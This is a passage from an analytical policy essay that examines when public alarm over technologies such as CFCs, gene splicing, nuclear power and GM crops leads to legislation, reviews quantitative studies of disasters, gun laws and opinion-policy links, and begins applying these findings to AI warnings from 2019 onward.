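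Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC production and then required a 50% cut by the late 1990s. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phaseout within a decade, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years. Strong evidence that chlorine had caused the Antarctic ozone hole came only after the signing. Early in 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still told the Senate that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. That March, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

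### The five conditions in these cases

The four cases produced five measures, counting the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol separately. Only Bhopal clearly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Americans read about the thalidomide near miss months after Congress had heard of the drug's effects, and the car safety law followed a scandal rather than an accident. No harmful event prompted the aerosol ban, so a visible event isn't strictly necessary, though the ban may be a special case because it cost consumers so little.

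People clearly agreed on what caused the thalidomide and Bhopal disasters. The argument over whether to blame drivers or manufacturers for car accidents never quite ended, but GM's conduct made the manufacturers much easier to blame. The ozone case shows that politicians can agree before scientists do. In 1986 scientists were still debating whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused the ozone hole, while the head of the EPA was already saying that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

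All five measures had predecessors. Kefauver's bill was a year old when the Post ran its story, and Johnson's reached Congress a week before GM's admission. State laws preceded both the federal right-to-know act and the aerosol ban. The United States had proposed an international ban on CFC aerosols, and the Vienna Convention had created a framework for a treaty, before the ozone hole was publicly known. This is good evidence for Kingdon's view that events help existing proposals. The measures' earlier origins also explain why the remedies in the drug law and the Toxics Release Inventory matched the harms poorly.

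Each measure also had organized advocates. The most effective advocates for the drug and car measures were senators with staff and the power to call witnesses. Environmental groups did more of the advocacy on ozone, beginning with the Natural Resources Defense Council, which helped Molina and Rowland publicize their warning.

Weak or divided opposition is the condition that fits these cases worst. In early 1962 Kefauver faced the drug industry, the medical profession and part of his own party, yet his bill passed unanimously that fall. The large car makers also looked strong at the start of 1966. Public alarm weakened these opponents, so their weakness was partly a result of the alarm rather than a separate condition for new law. Unanimous votes can also obscure compromises, such as the loss of Kefauver's price controls. The ozone case is the only one in which an important company broke with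 the rest of its industry before the law passed, and this happened twice in that case.

Because all of these cases ended in law, they can show that a condition isn't necessary for alarm to produce law, but not that any combination of conditions is enough. The delays ranged from three months to almost four years and were shortest when a bill was already before Congress.

| Measure | Delay | Earlier proposal | Main opponents | Result |
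|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 3 months after the Washington Post story | Kefauver's 1961 bill | Drug companies, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers | Proof of efficacy and stricter control of trials, but few measures on prices |
| Motor vehicle safety act, September 1966 | 10 months after Nader's book, 6 after GM's admission | Johnson's weaker bill of March 1966 | Car makers | Mandatory safety standards and notice of defects |
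| US aerosol ban, March 1978 | Almost 4 years after Molina and Rowland's warning | Oregon's ban and bills in other states | CFC producers and many aerosol companies | End of most CFC sprays, with other uses untouched |
| Right-to-know act, October 1986 | 22 months after Bhopal, 14 after Institute | State right-to-know laws | Chemical manufacturers | Emergency plans and the Toxics Release Inventory |
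| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months after the report of the ozone hole | US proposal for an international aerosol ban, Vienna Convention | European producers and governments, and DuPont until 1986 | Freeze on CFC production, then a 50% cut |

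## Cases in which alarm produced little law, or different law in different places

In the 1970s members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to control gene splicing, and none became law. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 frightened much of the country but led to only modest legislation. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, while American farmers planted tens of millions of acres of them. These cases are a harder test of the five conditions than the successes. Gene splicing and GM crops also allow close comparisons, because governments responded differently to the same technology at about the same time.

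### A warning from the scientists themselves

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, which copied it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack had telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford to object to a planned experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Berg could not be certain that the work was safe, so he postponed it.

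In July 1974, although nobody had been hurt, Berg and other leading biologists, including James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to suspend two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a resistance that their species lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

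In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Donald Fredrickson soon afterward became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how a panel of lawyers spent the third evening describing lawsuits for negligence. One of them suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules. This made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next day they voted to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people, including James Watson, voted against the final statement.

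The NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out). Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. This gave companies without federal grants little reason to comply, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) found that most industries had decided to do so voluntarily.

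The scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public. Time's *Doomsday* reports that they had alarmed it instead, that newspapers which had paid little attention to the subject ran scare headlines, and that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later.

### Cambridge passes a law and Congress does not

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how, in June 1976, a secretary to Mayor Alfred Vellucci noticed a newspaper cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". Vellucci knew little molecular biology but had fought Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to relieve the parking shortage. He called public hearings and asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Several Harvard biologists also opposed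 the laboratory.

The city council stopped the research for three months, then for four more, and asked a board of citizens to study the risk. Its members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In February 1977 the council accepted the board's advice to permit research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions, and banned P4 work. David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organize Asilomar, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed.

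In Washington, Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* adds that the commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Sullivan, a science journalist, reported in 1977 that some of the people who first raised the alarm were fighting the strictest provisions because new findings had convinced them that the work was safe. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that year, specialists had dismissed the idea that there was a serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into an epidemic germ.

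The universities lobbied hard. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard formed Friends of DNA with two other universities. The group hired a representative in Washington and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. A House chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill.

Harvard wanted a federal law that would override Cambridge's, and the NIH had drafted the first and mildest of the bills mainly to override local rules. Kennedy insisted that towns should be free to set stricter rules than the federal government's. Many of those involved could therefore have accepted some federal law, but they could not agree on which. Kennedy withdrew his bill in the fall of 1977. A House bill cleared committee the next year but also failed.

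The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to pass a law to divisions in Congress. Some members wanted strong penalties, others trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others preferred to leave the matter to towns. The lobbying surely deepened these divisions. The NIH guidelines also made it easier to do nothing, since a legislator could vote against a bill without leaving the research wholly unsupervised.

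Scientists may have been less united than they looked. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) claims that junior faculty risked their careers by objecting to senior colleagues' research. Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology, dropped out of the controversy and said that "all of us were feeling very pressured".

In January 1979 the NIH relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, especially those using *E. coli*. It had no record of harm from the experiments and was also under pressure from abroad. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a representative of European molecular biologists told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that European laboratories were already doing studies that American rules still blocked. Jonathan King of MIT objected that the NIH had no program to measure how dangerous the experiments were. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth called the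 changes an attempt to weaken the standards before Congress could write them into law. The NIH denied this and said the proposals predated the bills.

### Whether the scientists regretted it

James Watson campaigned against regulation of recombinant DNA research. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Paul Berg argues that scientists won the public's trust because they raised concerns about the research themselves. He adds that they avoided restrictive national legislation, and that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

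Fredrickson was more ambivalent. He wrote that the scientists, by restricting themselves, had put at risk the freedom their research depended on, and that half a decade of recriminations followed. In his memoir he added that the Asilomar rules limited experiments so severely that the risks became harder to discover. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, wrote in the memoir's foreword that the caution had delayed the field by two or three years at most and was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975.

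Berg's claim about trust is only partly convincing. Asilomar alarmed the public, and the alarm lasted. In 1981, when a biotechnology company wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, a local alderman asked how residents should feel about something that had frightened experts five years earlier. The company gave up on the site. Legislators in Washington seem to have been more reassured, since they left the rules to an agency that scientists advised.

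Fredrickson says that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, because the participants could not have foreseen it. That argument is fair for the 1975 decision, but it is a weaker defense of rules that stayed in place after the evidence had changed. By early 1979, Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organizer, was complaining that the NIH was relaxing those rules too slowly.

Scheffler shows that some companies came to prefer having local rules. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge over its neighbors, mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, but also because the political battle there was over while other towns might still ban the work. Biogen then discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and it worked with officials to restore them. It accepted inspections and fees and refused only an annual permit review, which could have closed a plant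 after the company had spent millions on it. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules may have done little to cause that growth, and several Californian firms looked for lenient towns instead, but the Boston record suggests that alarm did not simply hold the technology back.

### Three Mile Island

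On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) classes the harm from the radiation as too small to measure.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October that the main problems, including poor training, confusing procedures and complacent regulators, were with people rather than equipment. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, the NRC adopted stricter inspection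 and safety rules and Congress passed some legislation. The industry set up organizations to reform itself, one of which collects confidential reports from plants.

In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island probably caused most of this drop, though *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

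People often blame the accident for much more than that. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, point out that utilities ordered no new reactors in the following years, and they argue that activists and the media had taken decisions away from experts, most of whom still supported nuclear energy. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, conclude that the accident halted the growth of American nuclear power, and that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have avoided about 2.3 million premature deaths.

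The timing is a serious problem for this view. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. In 1976, California stopped approving new ones until the federal government found a way to dispose of the waste. Many other planned plants had already been abandoned when the accident happened. Poberejsky and Gex start from a national goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but at the 1978 rate, utilities would have ordered 44 from 1979 to 2000.

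High costs were a large part of nuclear power's trouble. Lanouette notes in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* that the Shoreham plant in New York took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete, and Diablo Canyon in California took 17 years and $5.6 billion. Utilities had begun both plants long before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but stricter rules after it added to the delays and costs.

Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of nuclear power's image to the two decades after 1955, which would mean the accident came late in the industry's decline. Their claim that Americans in general had turned against nuclear power by the mid-1970s is too strong, because 69% still approved of new plants in 1977. The claim is more accurate for regulators, state politicians and utilities. The industry lost its political protection first, then much of its remaining public support because of the accident.

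The accident therefore caused the training and inspection reforms, part of the fall in public support, and some of the extra cost of unfinished plants. Orders had collapsed before the accident. It may have prevented them from recovering during the 1980s, though nobody can observe what utilities would have done without it.

France also had substantial antinuclear groups, but its government kept building reactors. Its courts were weak and its ministries relied on their own experts, so protesters had few ways to stop a project, whereas American opponents could sue or lobby a state government. In Italy, a referendum after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led the country to close all its nuclear plants. This was a much stronger response to a foreign accident than Congress had made to the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

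### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle the later dispute over GM food, because commercial interests and ethical conflicts were already too entrenched. Yet the dispute was muted in Europe at first. Parts of the European Commission had promoted biotechnology since the early 1980s, and the European Union (EU) began authorizing GM crops in 1996, following the United States, Canada and Japan. Tiberghien and Papic describe how this changed between 1997 and 1999. In June 1999 a few governments led the EU's council of ministers into an unofficial moratorium on new approvals, to last until stricter rules on safety and labeling were ready.

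American farmers, meanwhile, adopted GM crops quickly. Around 2000, GM seed accounted for over half of US soybeans, a quarter of the corn and more than 70% of the cotton, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Pew Charitable Trusts reports a general scientific consensus that the products Europe was refusing posed no food safety risk, so differing evidence of danger can't explain the difference in policy.

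The most popular explanation is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). British ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe, but in 1996 the government announced that some people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. Genetic modification had nothing to do with BSE, but the same kind of official was now telling Europeans that GM soybeans were safe. Feedstuffs' *Origin of Europe's GMO woes*, from the American farm press, argues that these assurances undermined trust in regulators in Britain, France and Germany. AI Impacts reports that opposition to GM products rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999.

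The timing fits, but in those years scientists also announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep (in 1997), and campaigners were organizing against GM food. Europe had also begun to regulate genetic engineering strictly before the beef scandal. Denmark passed a tough law in 1986, and in 1990 the European Community adopted two directives that singled out genetic modification as a technique, whatever the properties of the resulting organism, although an organization of leading molecular biologists had urged the opposite. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* finds a wider shift: American rules on health and environmental risks were generally stricter until the mid-1980s, and European rules often were afterward. BSE is therefore a good explanation of why governments started using Europe's special approval system to reject GM crops, but it doesn't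 explain why Europe had that system.

Supermarkets acted on genetically modified (GM) ingredients before government ministers did. In the *Introduction* to a work on the dispute, Murphy and Levidow describe how protests led large retailers to remove these ingredients from their own-brand products. A supermarket lost little by doing this, while a chain that kept the ingredients risked becoming the campaigners' next target. The retailers' decision left seed companies with few powerful allies in the European food business.

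Trade interests better explain why so few European firms fought the EU's moratorium on GM crops than why it began. Many Americans suspected protectionism, and *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute* (Vogel and Cadot, 2001) points out that American and Swiss companies had a head start in the technology, so European competitors had less to lose from restrictions. But those companies were already ahead in 1996, when the EU was still approving their crops, and Europe went on importing GM grain for animal feed, more than 30 million tons a year by 2014.

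The United States had its own dispute over rBST, a genetically engineered hormone that makes cows give more milk. Critics feared that it would bankrupt small dairies. Congress took the unusual step of keeping the hormone off the market after the FDA had approved it, according to BOOM's *How We Got to Now*. A special review then agreed with the FDA that it was safe, and the ban expired. Most Americans didn't know how much GM food they were eating, and their regulators had not faced anything like the beef scandal.

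The European moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn. Scott notes in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that the Commission acted alone after a regulatory committee and the member governments had both failed to reach a decision. The United States had taken the dispute to the World Trade Organization the year before and eventually won. European farming changed little. A 2015 rule let EU countries opt out of growing GM crops, and nineteen did, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Gene Revolution Turns 25* (2021).

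The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Europe’s Continued Hostility to GM Crops Runs Afoul of Science, WTO* describes Europe's restrictions on GM crops as politicians defying science. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* quotes the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, as saying that Europeans did not want the food and that "It does not matter what research shows". On Fischer's view, a democracy may refuse a product because its people don't want it. The critics have the stronger argument about safety. But shoppers don't need a scientific reason to avoid a food, and officials who had been wrong about beef had good reason to offer more than another assurance. Labels would have let shoppers make that choice, whereas the moratorium kept new products even from people who would have bought them.

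### Which conditions were missing

| Condition | Gene splicing, Congress | Gene splicing, Cambridge | Three Mile Island | GM crops, Europe | GM crops, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible event | No, only a warning | No, only a planned laboratory | Yes | BSE, an unrelated harm | No |
| Agreed cause | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Proposal already drafted | Yes, several rival bills | Yes, the NIH guidelines | No leading bill | Yes, the 1990 approval rules | No leading bill |
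| Organized advocates | Yes, but split over local rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Weak or divided opponents | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are debatable, especially those for opponents. The most useful comparison is between Cambridge and Congress, which considered the same experiments in the same months and heard many of the same scientists argue against new restrictions. Harvard's professors had influence in Washington, but in Cambridge they faced a mayor who gained votes by fighting them and colleagues who testified to the danger. This comparison is better evidence that opponents matter than the cases where laws passed, because in those cases the alarm itself had weakened the opposition.

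Three Mile Island fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event about as well as Bhopal does, but it led to little new law. A focusing event and an agreed cause are therefore clearly not enough to produce a major law. No bill was already pending, as Kefauver's had been in 1962, and the Kemeny Commission had to work out its proposals after the accident. Congress also had less need to act because the NRC could already order most of the safety changes, so the small amount of new law understates how much regulation changed.

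European governments restricted GM crops although nobody had shown that the crops had harmed anyone, so the case fits the checklist poorly. The American ban on aerosol sprays also came before any observed harm, but scientists had at least identified how the sprays would cause harm.

The checklist also leaves out what happens if politicians do nothing. American opponents of gene splicing or GM crops needed a majority in both houses of Congress, and without one the work continued. In Europe a new crop could not be sold until officials approved it, so its opponents needed only enough governments to delay the decision. Three years into the moratorium, five of the EU's 15 members still opposed lifting it. The 1962 drug law had created a similar rule for American medicines by ending automatic approval.

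## Studies that compare many events

Suppose a country has 100 serious industrial accidents, and ten of them lead to new laws. Historians write about eight of those ten and two of the other ninety. Their readers will learn of ten accidents, eight of which led to new laws, although only ten of the 100 accidents did.

The same bias distorts explanations of why some events lead to laws. The laws on drugs, cars, chemicals and ozone all grew out of earlier proposals, so having a proposal ready seems to matter a great deal. Suppose the ten laws in the invented country did too. If a draft was also ready before ten of the ninety accidents that changed nothing, then half of the accidents with a draft led to a law. If a draft was ready before eighty of the ninety, only one in nine did, barely more than the one in ten among all accidents. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a list of events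 that includes the forgotten ones.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and reactor accidents

In *After Disaster*, Birkland tested his theory of focusing events by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention by counting news stories and testimony at congressional hearings. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most such events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it. After an oil spill, for example, a shipping company may want to discuss one captain's mistake, while environmental groups want to discuss how all tankers are built.

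The effect of a disaster also depended on who was already organized. For earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers wanted safer buildings and could tell Congress what to fund. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so hearings after them dealt more with relief for the victims. Such experts can stay active without public alarm. Birkland notes in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, though the public is much less aware of it.

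Birkland's counts of news stories and testimony measure attention, and many hearings lead to no law. The counts are therefore better evidence that disasters put issues on the agenda than that they change policy.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) is the best study that counts enacted laws. It covers 169 mass shootings in the United States from 1989 to 2014, along with 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states. It includes shootings that killed at least four people, were not connected to gangs or other crime, and were not mainly family killings.

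The researchers compared each state before and after a shooting with the other states over the same period. If gun bills rose by 30% in a state with a shooting and by 4% elsewhere, this method would attribute a 25% increase to the shooting (1.30/1.04 = 1.25). The method works only if the timing of shootings is unrelated to other causes of gun legislation. The researchers checked 32 possible predictors and found that only unemployment was significantly associated with more shootings. Higher unemployment was also associated with fewer gun bills, so it is unlikely to explain their results.

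Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in the average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths, but each of those deaths had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides. This estimate is imprecise, and the victims of the two kinds of killing differ in other ways. Shootings with more news coverage were followed by more bills, but they had also killed more people, so the researchers could not separate the effects of coverage and deaths.

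The effect on the laws that passed depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, not significant |
| Gun laws passed | +32% | +7%, not significant |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | +115% | A decrease, not significant |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

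The clearest change in the law after a mass shooting was that Republican legislatures loosened gun restrictions. A shooting made guns a more important issue, but legislators still disagreed on the remedy. One Florida Republican defended a law allowing more teachers to carry guns by saying it let the good guys stop the bad. Supporters of gun rights were also better organized. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

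National opinion did little to change this. Poliquin wrote after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that none of the 30 states with Republican-controlled legislatures banned assault weapons, although national polls showed majority support for a ban.

The results on whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions are less certain than those on the number of bills. For each law, the researchers paid two people to read a summary and judge which it did, and the two disagreed so often that only 37% of the laws could be used. The estimates for tightening laws are also imprecise. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to significantly more tightening under both parties, but this finding is based on only 11 cases, each a single state in a single year. The largest events may therefore have different effects from the typical one.

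### How often policy follows opinion

Gun policy may be unusual because one side is so well organized. Other researchers have compared opinion and policy across many issues, whether or not a disaster had occurred. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each American state, in areas such as abortion, health care and education. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

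These findings are compatible. Suppose that 55% of people in one state and 75% in another want drone pilots to have licenses, and only the second state requires them. Policy responds to opinion, since the state with more support has the requirement, but the majority in the first state still doesn't have the law it wants. Lax and Phillips found that policy was more responsive to opinion, and more likely to agree with the majority, on salient issues. That supports the link from salience to law, but their data compare issues at one time, so they can't show that an issue that becomes more salient will then get a law.

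Individual legislators match majority opinion somewhat more often than policy as a whole does. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a new law. Matsusaka (2024) compared the results of such votes with 4,094 earlier votes by legislators on the same 32 laws, and found that legislators had voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. This figure may not apply to obscure laws, because people rarely collect signatures against a law that has attracted little attention.

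A 2003 systematic review of published research concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and that this effect increases with salience and remains strong after accounting for interest groups and elites. The review also warned that its conclusions could be generalized only to a limited extent. One reason is that pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so studies that begin with polls leave out many issues that get little attention, on which politicians may have less reason to follow the public. A later book, Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, discusses data availability, salience and sampling bias together.

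*Democracy's Denominator* addressed the problem by starting with hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looking for polls on them. Across this broader range, opinion had little or no relationship with policy. This result differs so much from the 2003 review's that the "substantial" effect in the review can't be assumed to be typical.

### Whose opinion matters

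Policy may follow some people's opinions more than others'. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined whether 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 became law within four years. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. If that were true of AI, the large majorities who want regulation would matter only when richer people or businesses wanted it too.

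Several researchers disputed the result. Bashir (2015) questioned the statistical method with a simulation. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reexamined the middle and upper incomes and found more similar influence. The most thorough reply is *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026), which concentrates on Gilens's practice of comparing income groups only on policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. A small invented example shows what can go wrong:

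| Who likes the policies more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Among the policies that the affluent like more, a policy with 20 percentage points more support from the poor is 10 points more likely to become law. The same is true among the policies that the poor like more. But if each row contains the same number of policies, this pattern disappears when the two groups are combined. A policy then has a 40% chance of becoming law whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support it, so their opinions seem irrelevant. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

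Two explanations fit these numbers equally well. Legislators may follow the affluent and ignore the poor, or they may give both groups equal weight while something else, such as lobbying, adds 10 points to the chances of any policy that the affluent like more. Enns simulated data in which both groups had equal influence and found that Gilens's method still showed almost no influence for the poor. In other simulations, where only one group had influence, the method still wrongly attributed some influence to both after correcting for the paradox, because their opinions were so similar.

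The data therefore can't show either that politicians ignore ordinary people or that they treat everyone equally. They also don't measure the influence of billionaires, because the "affluent" in these studies are at the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family earning about $155,000. When Enns treated the public as one group, both public opinion and the positions of business groups predicted policy, and their effects did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

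*The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) was Gilens's reply to an earlier critique. He and Page had already accepted that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but attributed much of this to ordinary citizens agreeing with richer people. In a 2026 exchange with Enns on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted much of the technical argument but doubted that it changed the political conclusion that the rich have more influence. A reader of that exchange raised a selection problem. If proposals need some wealthy backers before pollsters ask about them, the data omit proposals that had none.

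### Comparisons written for AI policy

Few researchers have made comparable counts of events involving dangerous technologies. AI Impacts comes closer than most, with a list of 12 "warning signs" graded by how much harm they did and how relevant they were to what activists wanted. It lists some change in policy for ten of them. The exceptions are extreme weather, whose effect on climate policy is unclear, and the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which led to no significant change.

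Ten out of 12 isn't a success rate, because the list includes events that activists are known to have used and that people remember partly for their results. It also counts some results twice. Two unethical medical studies share one American law on research, and mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep share Europe's restrictions on GM crops. Another entry attributes the Vienna Convention to the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments adopted the convention two months before British scientists published the discovery. Still, the list is a useful warning against assuming that more harm means more law, since Dolly harmed nobody and Covid-19 killed millions.

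A more detailed comparison, written for people working on AI governance, examines when frightening events lead to international agreements. It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19, with shorter discussions of earlier epidemics. The cases were well documented, already familiar in debates about AI, and varied in outcome. Each is assessed on five conditions: an established international body, a clear cause, harm across borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready solution.

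The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty, because little harm crossed a border and the United States could correct the failures itself. Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months governments agreed on two binding conventions drafted by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Covid-19 also crossed borders, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. On this comparison, an AI disaster may not readily lead to an agreement unless governments build institutions and prepare solutions beforehand.

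The advice is sensible, but four main cases can't establish which of five conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so four cases leave out at least 28. Anyone judging whether governments had "compatible interests" already knows whether they signed a treaty. Choosing cases with different outcomes is better than studying only successes, but these are still cases that AI researchers already discuss.

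Fukushima is a closer comparison to Chernobyl. Both accidents received the highest international severity rating, and the same agency was in place both times, but Fukushima led only to a nonbinding action plan. A severe accident and an existing institution were therefore not enough to produce a binding treaty. Governments may have seen less need for new treaties in 2011 because they had already written some after Chernobyl.

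### Timing, direction and durability

The gun study gives the clearest evidence on timing, showing that attention to an event can produce more bills within a year. It doesn't show that most events produce laws that quickly, and many legislatures can't act until their next session. Governments can move faster when an international body is ready, as they did after Chernobyl.

The gun study is a strong reason not to assume that alarm leads to stricter rules. The counts provide much less evidence about whether policy changes last. Luca and colleagues recorded which laws passed but not whether legislators later repealed them, and Birkland's measures don't go beyond attention. Individual cases differ. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors but later restarted some, while Germany decided to close its reactors permanently.

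The results on direction may not apply well to AI because the parties' positions on it are less settled. American voters knew which party favored gun rights, but in July 2026 half of them agreed with neither party on AI. A Republican legislature might respond to an AI disaster with restrictions, money for AI defenses, or both.

A more basic difficulty is that the method compares states that had an event with states that did not, so it misses any response that is equally strong everywhere. If an AI model disabled banks across the country, bills might follow equally in all fifty states, and the estimated effect would be zero. Researchers could use the method to study how legislators respond to small, local AI accidents, such as a failure at one city's waterworks, if they listed every accident before looking for new laws. The results would be weak evidence about the response to a catastrophe,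 since even the gun study found a different pattern after the deadliest shootings it covered.

Warnings are even harder to count. Estimating how often they succeed would require a list of serious predictions about technologies, including those that politicians ignored and those that turned out to be wrong. The warning about CFCs led to a law before anyone had observed the harm, but it is famous largely because the chemists were right.

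## How AI warnings were received and what governments did, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Newspapers described it as too dangerous to release. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating to get attention, and some complained that nobody could check its claims without the model. No government restricted GPT-2. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

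Seven years later, in 2026, Anthropic also withheld a model, and the US Treasury secretary called in the heads of the country's largest banks. The two companies gave similar reasons for withholding their models, but by then outsiders could see much more of what AI could do.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites earlier research in which 47% of articles about AI explicitly discussed risks, but mentions of risk were declining by 2020 and 2021. The press therefore did not become steadily more worried after GPT-2.

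OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 let anyone try a capable model. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch. The number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share using language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures imply that the number of articles using such language rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because AI coverage grew overall.

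Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Fraud and cheating accounted for much of the change, but vague references to AI's dangers also roughly doubled. The first of the 2023 open letters appeared in the later period, so the study can't separate the letter's effect from that of the launch.

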